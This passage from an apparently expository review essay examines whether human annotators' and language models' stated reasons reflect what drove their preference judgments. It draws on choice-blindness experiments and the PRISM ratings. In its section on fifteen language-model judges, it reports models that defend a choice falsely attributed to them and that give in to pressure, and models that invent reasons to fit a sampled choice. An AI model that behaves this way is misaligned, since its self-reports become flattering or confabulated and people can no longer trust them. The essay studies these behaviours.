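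Which hand people used may explain some of these results. In an earlier experiment by Nakajima and other colleagues, participants wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, which led them to pick items with the other hand. Those using their right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, while those using their left took 63% from the leftmost. This probably matters less for the stockings, since those shoppers only had to name the best pair. The supermarket study recorded what customers took but not their reasons, so it replicates only the part of the stockings experiment about what people chose.

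### Which reports to trust

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can report their thoughts reliably when the information is still in short-term memory. Information stays there briefly while someone is paying attention to it. The best reports therefore come from people who think aloud during a task, or who answer a specific question about it immediately afterwards. People have to infer an answer if they never paid attention to the information, or if the question comes too late or is too general.

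By this standard, many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review were bad. In one experiment, participants accepted a series of electric shocks, and the interviewer then asked why they had taken more than average. They couldn't have remembered the answer, because they hadn't been comparing themselves with anyone at the time. Interviewers also asked how people would have reacted under different conditions, which participants couldn't have remembered either.

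Both sides discuss a classic experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked participants to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later said that the hint had helped.

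Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. The people who left it out had experienced the solution as a single step, so the hint may have passed through their attention too quickly to remember. But Maier had also shown some participants a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said it had helped and the real hint hadn't. Forgetting can explain why they left out the real hint, but not why they credited the useless one. Nisbett and Wilson's theory explains that better, since a twirling weight looks like a plausible source of the idea.

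Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are paying attention to, what they feel and plan, and what conclusions they reach along the way. Ericsson and Simon reply that their model predicts people can report just this kind of information. All four also agree that people infer an answer when they have nothing to remember.

Annotators can report what they noticed more reliably than how much it influenced them. An annotator who writes "I checked whether employees qualify" is reporting something they did, while one who writes "accuracy mattered most" is making a judgment about causes. Specific details also make a report more credible. Ericsson and Simon give the example of someone who says they solved a problem by using subgoals. That claim alone is weak evidence, but it would be hard for the person to name relevant subgoals immediately without remembering them. The "flurk" note in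 HelpSteer2 is specific enough to suggest that the annotator noticed the request to rephrase the problem in English, but not that the request decided their choice.

HelpSteer2's annotators had to justify their verdicts rather than recall what they had thought. Having them think aloud as they read would give better evidence of how they chose, especially through what they said before they had a favourite.

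### A language model as the observer

A language model that writes criteria for a preference pair is in much the same position as the observers in the job-applicant experiment. It didn't make the choice, so it has to work out which differences would plausibly lead someone to prefer one response. It has also learned from people's written explanations of what they like, and probably reproduces many of the same theories. When its criteria agree with annotators' notes, both may reflect the same theory rather than what caused the choice. This is an inference, since none of these experiments involved language models or preference pairs.

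The comparison isn't exact, because the observers had only a general description, whereas a model reads both responses and often knows which one won. This makes it easier for the model to produce the reason an annotator would give. But methods such as Inverse Constitutional AI also test their criteria against many labels, which the observers never did. If a criterion correctly predicts the labels on new pairs, that is evidence for it beyond its plausibility.

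That test still can't separate accuracy from length when accurate tax answers are nearly always longer. If a model and an annotator both assume that accuracy is what counts, the annotator's note, the model's criterion and the criterion's success on new pairs could all point to accuracy, even if length had produced the choices.

Agreement is more reassuring where people have a good theory of their own judgments, as they did for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson expect such theories wherever a culture or profession has clear rules and gives people feedback on how well they follow them. Annotation guidelines could have the same effect. If annotators actually put correctness before formatting, as HelpSteer2's guidelines required, their notes will often be right. But a model that had read the guidelines could give the same reasons without seeing any notes.

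Annotators and models may also miss the same causes. Neither is likely to mention that a response won because the previous pair was unusually bad, and a model that sees only one pair at a time cannot detect this effect.

Nisbett and Wilson propose a stricter standard, under which a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's. To apply this standard to annotators, researchers would compare the annotators' reasons with reasons a model wrote for the same choices, and check which better predict how the choices change when someone changes the named features.

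Annotators should have the advantage when they have information the model lacks. Nisbett and Wilson mention unusual personal reactions, theories specific to a subculture, and knowledge of what one was attending to or trying to do. An annotator may know that exclamation marks always irritate them, or that they read only half of Response B. A model could work out "B was more accurate" from the pair alone, but not "I stopped reading A when it said employees could claim the deduction."

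## Swapped choices: annotators explaining a selection they did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that shoppers as a group overlooked the effect of position, but not that any one shopper's reason was wrong. Psychologists at Lund University found a way to check individual reasons. They let people choose between two options, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. If someone praises a feature that only the rejected option has, that feature can't explain the choice.

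### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, on some trials, explained the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand over the rejected face instead.

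Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even when they could look for as long as they liked and the two faces were quite different, they noticed no more than 27%. Including swaps they identified only afterwards, the overall total was at most 26%. Of the participants who missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had tried this on them.

Raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped then found the reasons for swapped and real choices equally emotional, detailed and confident. The reasons were also about the same length, and participants were no more likely to have nothing to say after a swap. They questioned their own motives slightly more often after a swap, but in only 5% of the reports on swapped faces. However, the reports averaged fewer than 40 characters, which leaves little room for differences to show.

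Some of the reasons were clearly false. One participant who had chosen a blonde woman was shown the swapped photograph of a dark-haired woman and gave her dark hair as the reason for the choice. Other reasons fitted only the original choice. For example, one participant said "because she smiled" while holding a picture of a solemn face. Johansson and colleagues could classify only a minority of reasons this confidently, since reasons such as "she has a nice face" could apply to anyone.

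The effect occurs with food and drink as well as photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010), supermarket shoppers compared two jams or two teas, then sampled what was supposedly their favourite again and explained the choice. The researchers had secretly switched the contents. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

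### Fifty annotators

Wu adapted the method to preference pairs. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of short AI responses from HH-RLHF. On four of the 20 trials, the page that asked for a justification showed the response the participant had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

Participants objected on 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Thirty-nine people missed all four of their swaps. The other 11 made all the objections but still missed 26 of their 44 swaps. The interval should be somewhat wider, because it treats the 200 trials as independent even though the objections came from so few people.

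Wu then used language models to work out which response each justification described, and checked the results by hand.

| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Traces to the original response | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that only the original contained |
| Traces to the swapped response | 42 | 21% | Praises a list of steps that only the swapped response contained |
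| Generic | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one pair, the user asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose an answer saying that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning and came to be associated with the Devil. The justification page instead showed an answer that calls Lucifer a planet and doesn't explain the name. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate for mentioning "the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun".

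That detail can't be why the participant made the original choice, because it came from the answer they had rejected. But someone reading the note next to the swapped answer would have no reason to doubt it. A method that turns annotators' notes into principles might derive "prefer specific, accurate information" from the note, which is a sensible rule but doesn't explain this choice.

Only 42 justifications clearly defended the wrong response, far fewer than the 91% figure might suggest. Another 69 trace to the original response. Those participants may have written from memory without reading the page closely, and so missed the swap. Their reasons could be as good as any they gave on ordinary trials. The 71 generic justifications fit either response.

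The categories also involve some guesswork. When Wu had three more models review the justifications that seemed to trace to the swapped response, 13 changed category. Participants also wrote roughly 300 justifications on ordinary trials. Classifying those the same way would show how often a justification seems to fit the response its writer rejected, even without a swap.

### What a missed swap shows about ordinary reasons

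Wu's design made the swap hard to notice. The justification page showed only one response and no A or B label, so participants had to compare that response with their memory of the two texts they had just read. Wu points out that professional annotation platforms often keep both responses on screen.

Many participants may also have had only a weak preference. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Someone who hardly cares which response is better has little reason to remember which one they picked. An annotator who knows tax law and chose the correct answer about home offices would be much more likely to object if the page showed the wrong answer as their choice.

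Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Another 11 had objected at least once, so 20 of the 50 participants showed some awareness of the swap.

The experiment shows that people can write a fluent, specific reason for a choice they didn't make, but not that their reasons for real choices are false. Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility when they discuss how similar the two kinds of reason looked. On a "radical reading", they write, confabulation could be the norm, and truthful reporting would need to be argued for.

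The similarity suggests that we can't pick out the accurate notes by how confident and detailed they sound, but it doesn't show that few notes are accurate. Suppose that 70% of annotators' notes are accurate, and that accurate and inaccurate notes are equally likely to sound confident and detailed. A note that sounds confident and detailed then still has a 70% chance of being accurate.

Swapped trials are also a poor model of ordinary ones because what the page shows as the annotator's choice conflicts with what they may remember choosing. In at least 69 cases, the annotator seems to have relied on memory over the page. On an ordinary trial, the two agree, so the annotator's explanation is more likely to be about the response they chose. It could still be wrong about why they chose it, and swapping the responses wouldn't reveal that mistake.

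Wu changed only what people saw after choosing, so the labels weren't wrong in this experiment either. To study the effect of wrong labels, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with some labels reversed at random. For the smaller of two models, reversing 30% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points but more than halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses.

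When Wu reversed half the labels, they no longer carried any information about what people preferred. The smaller model trained on them still tended to give longer responses higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.39. A reward model's scores can therefore correlate with length even if its training labels do not favor longer responses. A criterion extracted from that model's scores would describe the model rather than the annotators.

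### Swaps that people noticed but didn't mention

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue that people in these experiments often notice the swap and say nothing. They ran a computer version with eight swaps in 30 trials. One group of 41 people chose between colour photographs, and another of 23 chose between black-and-white faces. Afterwards, they told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs.

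Participants reported a little under 60% of the swaps as they happened. They later picked out 135 of the 206 they hadn't reported, or 65.5%. Most of these came from the photograph group, who picked out 83% of their unreported swaps, compared with 29% for the face group. Some of the correct picks were probably lucky guesses, especially with the faces, where people also wrongly picked out about 9% of the unswapped pairs. Pairs of short AI responses may be closer to the faces than to the photographs in how easy they are to remember.

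The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not people reported them. In the face group, they widened even after swaps that people neither reported nor picked out later. This suggests that people reacted to the swaps in some way, but not necessarily consciously.

Grassi and colleagues report that a 2023 paper from Johansson and Hall's research group found that pupils widened even for undetected swaps. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had cited unpublished eye-tracking results in which pupils widened only for detected swaps, and had taken this as strong support for the view that people are truly unaware of the rest.

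Ten people in the photograph group never reported a swap. Nine said they had thought the swap was part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. Their explanations were false even though they weren't confabulating, and a researcher reading them would have had no way to tell. Annotators paid to fill in a justification box might do the same if they think they clicked the wrong response or that the website made a mistake.

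The size of the effect also depends on what counts as noticing the swap. Grassi and colleagues counted any explanation that clearly referred to the original picture, whereas Wu required an explicit objection. Under the looser rule, Wu's 69 justifications about the original response could count as detections along with the 18 objections, raising the detection rate from 9% to as much as 43.5%.

Other experiments have found traces of the original choice in people who didn't object. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces seemed, then showed them three of their ratings changed by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants missed about 41% of these changes. But when they learned of the changes and tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the false rating in only 3%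 of cases. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered some of the answers people in Argentina gave about their political opinions. People were less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't detected the change.

So the 91% in Wu's experiment is best read as the share of swaps that people did not object to, which is probably larger than the share they failed to notice. Even when people notice a swap, not objecting is a problem for anyone collecting written reasons, because they end up explaining a response they did not choose.

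### Fifteen language-model judges

Developers sometimes use language models in place of human annotators, so Wu ran a similar test on 15 models from eight providers. Each model compared two responses, chose one and explained why. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other response ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that response stronger. The model's first answer was still in the conversation.

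Nine of the models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. In a pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 first chose Response B for steering the conversation towards a solution and called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. After the false attribution, it praised A as clear and focused and criticized B for introducing a confusing tangent.

The correct answer was written a few lines above, so the low acceptance rates don't show that the models had insight into their choices. Wu therefore repeated the test with a first answer that named the choice but gave no reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also accepted significantly more false attributions. Six models still caught nearly all of them. Some models apparently relied on their earlier reasons to notice the contradiction, while others could notice it from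 the stated choice alone or by rereading the responses.

Pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the follow-up message named the model's real choice but said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models for which Wu had clean data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%.

Wu reports that models accepted false attributions more readily when their first preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as "weak" if it disagreed with the human label in the dataset. On those trials, the model was falsely told it had chosen the response people preferred, so it may sometimes have accepted the claim because that response was better. Most of the 15 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

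A further experiment, in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), tested whether a model's later explanation reveals why it made a choice. Researchers picked the model's choice by random sampling, placed it in the conversation and asked the model about it. In about 99% of cases, the model's later preference matched the sampled choice, and its explanations followed that choice too. When the researchers put both a secret choice and a reason for it in the conversation beforehand, the model gave that reason. So models can repeat a reason that is already in the conversation, but without one, they produce a reason to suit the choice.

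This matters for methods that use a model to explain an annotator's label. A rubric generator is less able to notice a swapped label than Wu's judges, since it didn't make the choice and has no earlier answer to check against. If someone reversed the label on the tax pair, the generator would probably write that Response A was friendlier and more concise. Kawabata and Sugawara's experiment with rubrics suggests that the opposite choice can usually be justified too. An easy way to test how far the generator's explanations depend on the responses themselves would be to reverse a sample of labels and count how often its output disputes the label.

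Telling a model whose choice it is explaining may also change the result. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran et al., 2025) found that a model tended to keep an earlier answer when it could see that answer, but not when the answer was attributed to another model. In that case, it changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. A model may therefore defend a human annotator's label less strongly than its own, unless the prompt tells it to explain why the winner is better, as many rubric generators' prompts do.

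If models are to explain their own judgments, the safest approach is to save the reasons they give while judging rather than ask for new ones later. Saved reasons can't have been influenced by a later message, though they may still be rationalizations of a preference the model had before it began to write.

### When the swap changes the next choice

Accepting a swap can also affect what people choose later. In Johansson and colleagues' 2013 study, 40 people chose between faces as before, and the experimenters swapped three of the 15 pairs. Participants explained their choice and rated both faces for those three pairs and for three that weren't swapped. They then went through all 15 pairs again, with no swaps.

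A second experiment left out the ratings and tested whether a longer look at the rejected face was enough to change people's minds. Twenty people went through the usual swaps. Another 20 held either the chosen or the rejected face for ten seconds, but the experimenter never presented the rejected face as their choice. The table shows how often people's second choice matched their first.

| What happened after the first choice | Received the chosen face | Received the rejected face |
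|---|---|---|
| Swap trick, with ratings | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Swap trick, without ratings | 83.3% | 61.6% |
| Longer look, no trick | 88.3% | 78.3% |

In the first experiment, the swap lowered consistency by almost 37 percentage points. The figure for undetected swaps alone was 43.8%. People probably missed more swaps when they didn't care much about the choice, and those choices would have been less consistent anyway. Comparing all swapped trials with all ordinary ones avoids this problem, because the experimenters decided at random which pairs to swap.

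A longer look at the rejected face lowered consistency by ten points, which could be due to chance. The swap without ratings lowered it by about 22 points. Johansson and colleagues conclude that exposure can't explain the change, and they think people partly infer what they like from what they believe they chose. Exposure may still have contributed, since each percentage in the second experiment comes from only 60 choices.

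One way to check whether annotators have settled preferences is to show them the same pair twice. People repeated 93% of their ordinary choices between faces, which by this test indicates very settled preferences, but the rate fell close to 50% when they had held a single false belief about which face they had picked. An annotator's consistency may therefore depend partly on remembering, or being shown, what they chose before.

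The change in preference may not last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) point out that participants in the Lund studies always rated the supposedly chosen face first, which could have raised its rating. They had 32 people in Singapore type their reasons on a computer, and moved the ratings to a separate task about six minutes later. Participants detected 16.9% of the swaps at the time, a rate similar to that in the original experiment.

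On ordinary trials with an explanation, people rated the chosen face 0.91 standard deviations above the rejected one. After a swap, they still rated the face they had really chosen higher, but only by 0.38. When 25 people rated the faces again about two weeks later, the gap was 0.58 for ordinary trials and 0.55 for swapped ones, so the effect of the swap had disappeared.

Political opinions may be different. In two experiments, the first with 140 people, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues gave participants false feedback about their own answers on political issues and found lasting changes towards the false answers (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 2018). In a doctoral thesis that includes this work, *The malleability of political attitudes* (2020), Strandberg adds that the changes were much larger when people had also argued for the false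 answer. But Rieznik and colleagues found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, although an earlier Swedish study had found one.

People can also disown a choice they did make. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected the face they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong movement, and that this changed their later preferences. An annotator who wrongly thinks they misclicked might likewise reject a response they preferred.

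## The PRISM ratings: stated priorities against what people reward

Swapping a choice lets researchers check one reason for one choice. Policy capturing lets them compare a person's broader claim, such as "accuracy matters most to me", with weights estimated from many of that person's judgments. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* for 1,396 people who said what they wanted from AI models and then rated the models' answers.

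### Estimating weights from ratings

Suppose someone rates four answers to the tax question from 0 to 100.

| | Two sentences | Four paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 60 |
| Correct | 50 | 70 |

A regression finds the weights that come closest to reproducing the ratings. In this case, the fit is exact:

rating = 40 + 10 × correct + 20 × long

Here "correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "long" is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. This person gives 20 points for length and 10 for accuracy. If they say accuracy matters twice as much to them as length, they have the weights reversed.

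This works only because accuracy and length vary separately. If we had only the short wrong answer and the long correct one, any way of splitting their 30-point difference between accuracy and length would fit the ratings.

Someone who doesn't know tax law has to infer an answer's accuracy, though the example treats it as something the person can see. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model describes this kind of inference. The person uses visible cues, such as an answer's length or the name of an official form, to judge a quality such as accuracy, and that judgment leads to the rating. *Determinants of linear judgment*, which combined results from 259 judgment tasks, found that people's judgments from cues were fairly accurate on average.

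People can therefore explain a rating by the quality they perceived ("it seemed accurate") or by a cue ("it was long"). They may be right about the quality without knowing which cues made them perceive it.

### What people know about their own weights

Psychologists have compared reported and estimated weights for decades. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early work in 1971. In Chen and colleagues' summary of the findings, self-insight is real but partial, and it depends on how researchers measure it.

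Instead of asking people for their weights, researchers can show them several estimated policies and ask which is theirs. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, used this approach and found that many people could pick out their own policy from among other people's. Recognizing a policy may be easier than stating its weights.

Recognition can also be an unreliable test of self-insight, though. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British family doctors tried to identify their own prescribing policies. They were no better at recognizing the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had estimated from their prescribing. So a doctor who fails to recognize an estimated policy may just find policies hard to recognize in that format. In a second study, 30 doctors' ratings of what influenced them resembled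 the pattern of information they had chosen to look at, but not the pattern of information that had affected their judgments. The doctors may have known what they paid attention to, which Ericsson and Simon would expect people to report best.

The strongest evidence that people can report their weights accurately comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Morris, Carlson and colleagues analysed about 240 people in each of three experiments. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described in a table by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. They then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them.

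For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the weights the person reported and the weights that best fitted their choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. They had asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

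Part of this success was easy, because about half the participants in the studies of homes seemed to choose by a single attribute and only had to name it. Without these participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82, and the figure for films was 0.52.

Other people then saw a participant's choices and tried to estimate that participant's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. These observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants therefore met Nisbett and Wilson's standard of explaining themselves more accurately than an observer could. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely source of the advantage, although participants could also have drawn on other knowledge about themselves.

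They also suggest why older studies found less insight. Those studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up, but only 40% of the participants here seemed to do so. Fitting the wrong kind of policy can make a participant's accurate report look wrong.

Annotators have a harder task than the participants in Morris and colleagues' study, who saw "size" listed with a value in a table of homes. An AI response doesn't list its accuracy. Morris and colleagues also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. They accept that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when it isn't listed explicitly.

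People can also have trouble putting their preferences into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI model more effectively by making choices than by writing them down, apparently for this reason. Many didn't realize which method worked better for them. The homes and films studies gave participants a list of attributes, so participants never had to decide what to mention.

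### Survey answers and 29,347 ratings

PRISM, the dataset that Chen and colleagues used, records both what people say they value and what they reward. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Before talking to any model, participants used sliders to rate how much various attributes of an AI model's responses mattered to them. Seven of these attributes reappeared later in the study: being factual, helpful, well written, safe, creative, open to several viewpoints, and in line with the participant's values.

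The 1,396 participants who went on to the next stage typically had six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. After the conversation, they rated how well their favourite answer had done on the seven attributes and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it.

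Kirk and colleagues found only a weak correlation between what people said in the survey was important to them and the reasons they later gave for their choices. Using safety as an example, they suggest that people may believe or claim they care about it but focus on something else during a conversation. People may also find none of the answers safe, or never raise a topic where safety matters.

Chen and colleagues compared the survey answers with the ratings. They used relative priorities because nearly everyone had called some attributes important, with average scores of 90 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality. To calculate a relative priority, they subtracted the person's average score from their score for the attribute, then divided by the spread of their scores. A factuality score of 95 shows a strong relative priority if the person gave everything else about 60, but shows no relative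 priority if they gave everything 95.

They then fitted a regression to 29,347 responses:

rating = α + Σ βₖxₖ + μ + π + error

α is a separate baseline for each conversation, so the regression compares only answers that one person rated for one opening message. Each xₖ is the answer's value on feature k relative to the other answers in the conversation, and βₖ is the weight on that feature. μ and π adjust for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

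Chen and colleagues measured 12 features. Seven were text proxies, which a program could compute from the text to stand in for the surveyed attributes. The survey hadn't asked about the other five. The table gives some of the weights, in rating points per standard deviation of the feature.

| Feature of the answer | Surveyed attribute it stands for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | 5.56 |
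| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | Helpful | 3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | 1.93 |
| No cut-off endings or repetition | Well written | 1.58 |
| Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | Factual | −0.51 |
| Cautions and caveats | Safe | 0.05 |

The model's identity and the answer's position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven text proxies raised this to 22.6%, adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all 12 raised it to 25.6%. A developer who knew only the survey questions would have overlooked features at least as closely associated with the ratings as the proxies are.

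The length result fits what Findeis and colleagues found for a length principle on PRISM, but it doesn't show that people like padding. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep their answers to about 50 words. The median was 57, and about 13% of the answers broke off mid-sentence. People who prefer 70 words to 40 may often be choosing the answer with enough information, and the same may not hold when the choice is between four paragraphs and two sentences.

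Differences between models can't fully explain the result either. Later in each conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model, and longer answers still scored higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation. These results are only associations.

### Three ways to measure an attribute

To find out whether stated priorities match ratings, researchers also have to measure how factual or helpful each answer was. Chen and colleagues did this in three ways.

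- The text proxy is a single measurement. For factuality, it counts numbers and capitalized words (other than at the start of a sentence) per 100 words. A wrong tax answer that cites a form number and a date could score well.
- The weighted composite combines all 12 features. The weights come from how well each feature predicts participants' own ratings of, say, factuality. If people tend to find longer answers more factual, length counts towards the factuality score.
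- The perceived profile is the average score that other participants gave a model for the attribute when they had chosen one of its answers. It describes the model that wrote the answer, so every answer from that model gets the same score.

They built the composites and profiles from half the participants and tested them on the other half. They also adjusted the profiles in case people's priorities had influenced their perceptions.

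For each measure, the weight on an attribute is β + γS, where S is the participant's relative priority for that attribute. A positive γ means that people who care more about the attribute also reward it more. In the planned test using text proxies, the average γ over the seven attributes was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25, so stated priorities had no detectable relationship with the ratings on average.

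The other measures gave different results. The table shows the average γ when Chen and colleagues tested each measure separately and when they put all three into one regression. The intervals allow for uncertainty in constructing the measures.

| Measure of the attribute | Separately | Together | 95% interval, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.17 to 0.15 |
| Weighted composite | 0.42 | 0.33 | −0.10 to 0.56 |
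| Perceived profile | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.15 to 1.13 |

People who gave an attribute a higher priority tended to favour models that others perceived as strong on it. The effect is small, at less than one point on a 100-point scale when both the priority and the attribute are one standard deviation higher.

The match between stated priorities and what people reward isn't just a result of some people being keener on good models, whatever attributes they name. The seven profiles do rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.92, so a model that people find factual is usually one they also find helpful. But when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06. After they removed the quality common to all seven profiles, pairing each priority with its own profile still gave an average γ of 0.29, clearly above zero.

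But the result varied by measure. With all three measures in the regression, γ for the profiles was 1.50 for helpfulness and 1.43 for good writing, but only 0.17 for values, which could easily be chance. The low figure may come from how the values profile is built, since it averages other people's judgments of whether a model reflected their values. A model could score highly because it suited most participants and still offend someone who cares a lot about values and holds different ones.

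### Asking for shorter answers

The survey never asked about length, but some participants mentioned it in the comments they wrote after a conversation. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to detect these remarks and found that 7% of participants asked for a shorter answer at least once, while 24% asked for a longer one at least once.

For each participant, they calculated the share of conversations with requests for shorter answers minus the share with requests for longer ones, leaving out the conversation whose ratings they were trying to explain. A score one standard deviation higher went with a length weight 0.78 points lower. If this relationship stayed linear, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a weight about 6.2 points lower than someone who made no requests about length. That would roughly cancel the average weight of 5.56.

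The relationship held for requests from earlier conversations alone. A request written before a rating can't be a rationalization of it, so the participants who commented on length seem to have known something about how it affected their ratings, or at least about what they would do next. Their relative priorities for the seven surveyed attributes added no detectable information about the length weight.

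Requests from the same conversation had no detectable relationship with that conversation's length weight. Chen and colleagues don't explain this, but one possible reason is that people comment on the whole conversation, while the ratings concern only the first set of answers. People also make requests in response to what they have just read. Someone may ask for more detail because all four answers had too little, and the differences between those answers would then be weak evidence of that preference.

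The rules also missed around four-fifths of the requests people made, according to an independent coder who checked a sample. They often missed indirect requests, such as one for more examples. About three-quarters of the requests they did detect were genuine. The percentages of participants are therefore probably too low, and the missed requests leave some doubt about the size of the effect.

### "I chose it because it was helpful"

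The ratings of reasons are about particular choices, so they are the closest thing in PRISM to an annotator's note. Chen and colleagues checked whether these reasons matched measurable differences between the chosen answer and the others, or matched the participant's own perception of the answer.

The reasons participants gave had almost no relationship with the measured features, but were much more closely related to their own ratings of the answer. On a standardized scale where 1 means that two things move together exactly, the association with a reason was 0.03 for the matching text proxy, 0.05 for length, and 0.55 for the participant's rating of the answer on the same attribute. The association with ratings was also fairly specific to the attribute. People who credited helpfulness had usually rated the answer as helpful, and their ratings of its creativity or safety made little difference.

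When someone says "I chose this response because it was helpful", they may be accurately describing how the answer seemed to them, but they don't say what made it seem helpful. In PRISM, people perceived answers with lists and headings as slightly more helpful, and answers with refusals or disclaimers as slightly less helpful. Longer answers seemed more factual. A participant could truthfully cite helpfulness without having noticed that the layout contributed to that impression.

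Such a reason can pass the counterfactual test for faithfulness, because the participant might well have rejected an answer that seemed unhelpful. But a developer can change only the text, and can't tell from the reason whether to add information or bullet points.

The cues may also be good ones. Nobody checked whether the answers in PRISM were true, and a longer answer may have seemed more factual because it contained more facts. The associations between single features and perceptions were small, at no more than 0.09 in the main comparison. The composites also predicted new perceptions poorly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12. The 12 features didn't capture most of what made an answer seem factual or helpful, and that could have been the substance of the answer.

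The timing of the ratings weakens the evidence that participants' stated reasons drove their choices. They rated the answer's performance and their reasons together, after the conversation, using questions with nearly the same wording. Someone who had already settled on a favourite could have rated it highly for helpfulness and then cited helpfulness as the reason, much as the students who disliked the cold teacher came to dislike his accent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the close match could reflect such reconstruction.

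### Why priorities and ratings differ

People's stated priorities match the perceived profiles, which is evidence that the near-zero result for text proxies isn't explained entirely by people not knowing what they value. If it were, their priorities should also fail to match better measures of the attributes. PRISM can't show whether people are generally unaware of the effect of length, because the survey never asked them about it, and those who brought up length themselves were right on average.

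Poor measurement is a more convincing explanation for part of the gap. The proxy for factuality, a count of capitalized words, had almost no relationship with how factual people found an answer, and the proxy for safety had none with how safe they found it. A stated priority for factuality can hardly match such a proxy. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such tests compare two reconstructions of a person's policy, one that a researcher estimates from judgments and one that the person describes. When the two disagree, either could be wrong.

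But poor proxies don't fully explain the mismatch between priorities and ratings. The proxies for good writing and for covering several viewpoints corresponded slightly to what people perceived, and the proxy for helpfulness hardly at all. If measurement were the main problem, priorities should have matched the ratings best for the first two attributes. Their estimates were 0.13 and 0.10, well within the range of chance, while the clearest sign of a match was for helpfulness, at 0.69. All three estimates are imprecise, so this is only a modest objection.

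Averaging may explain some of the profiles' advantage. With 7,978 conversations and 21 models, each half of the participants supplied an average of about 190 judgments per model, enough for errors in individual judgments to tend to cancel out. The text proxies and composites describe single answers, so they don't benefit from this averaging. The profiles also come only from answers that people chose, which may make some models look better than they were. Because the result for the composites wasn't clearly different from the result for either the text proxies or the profiles, the study doesn't establish that the match improves steadily as a measure gets closer to what people perceive.

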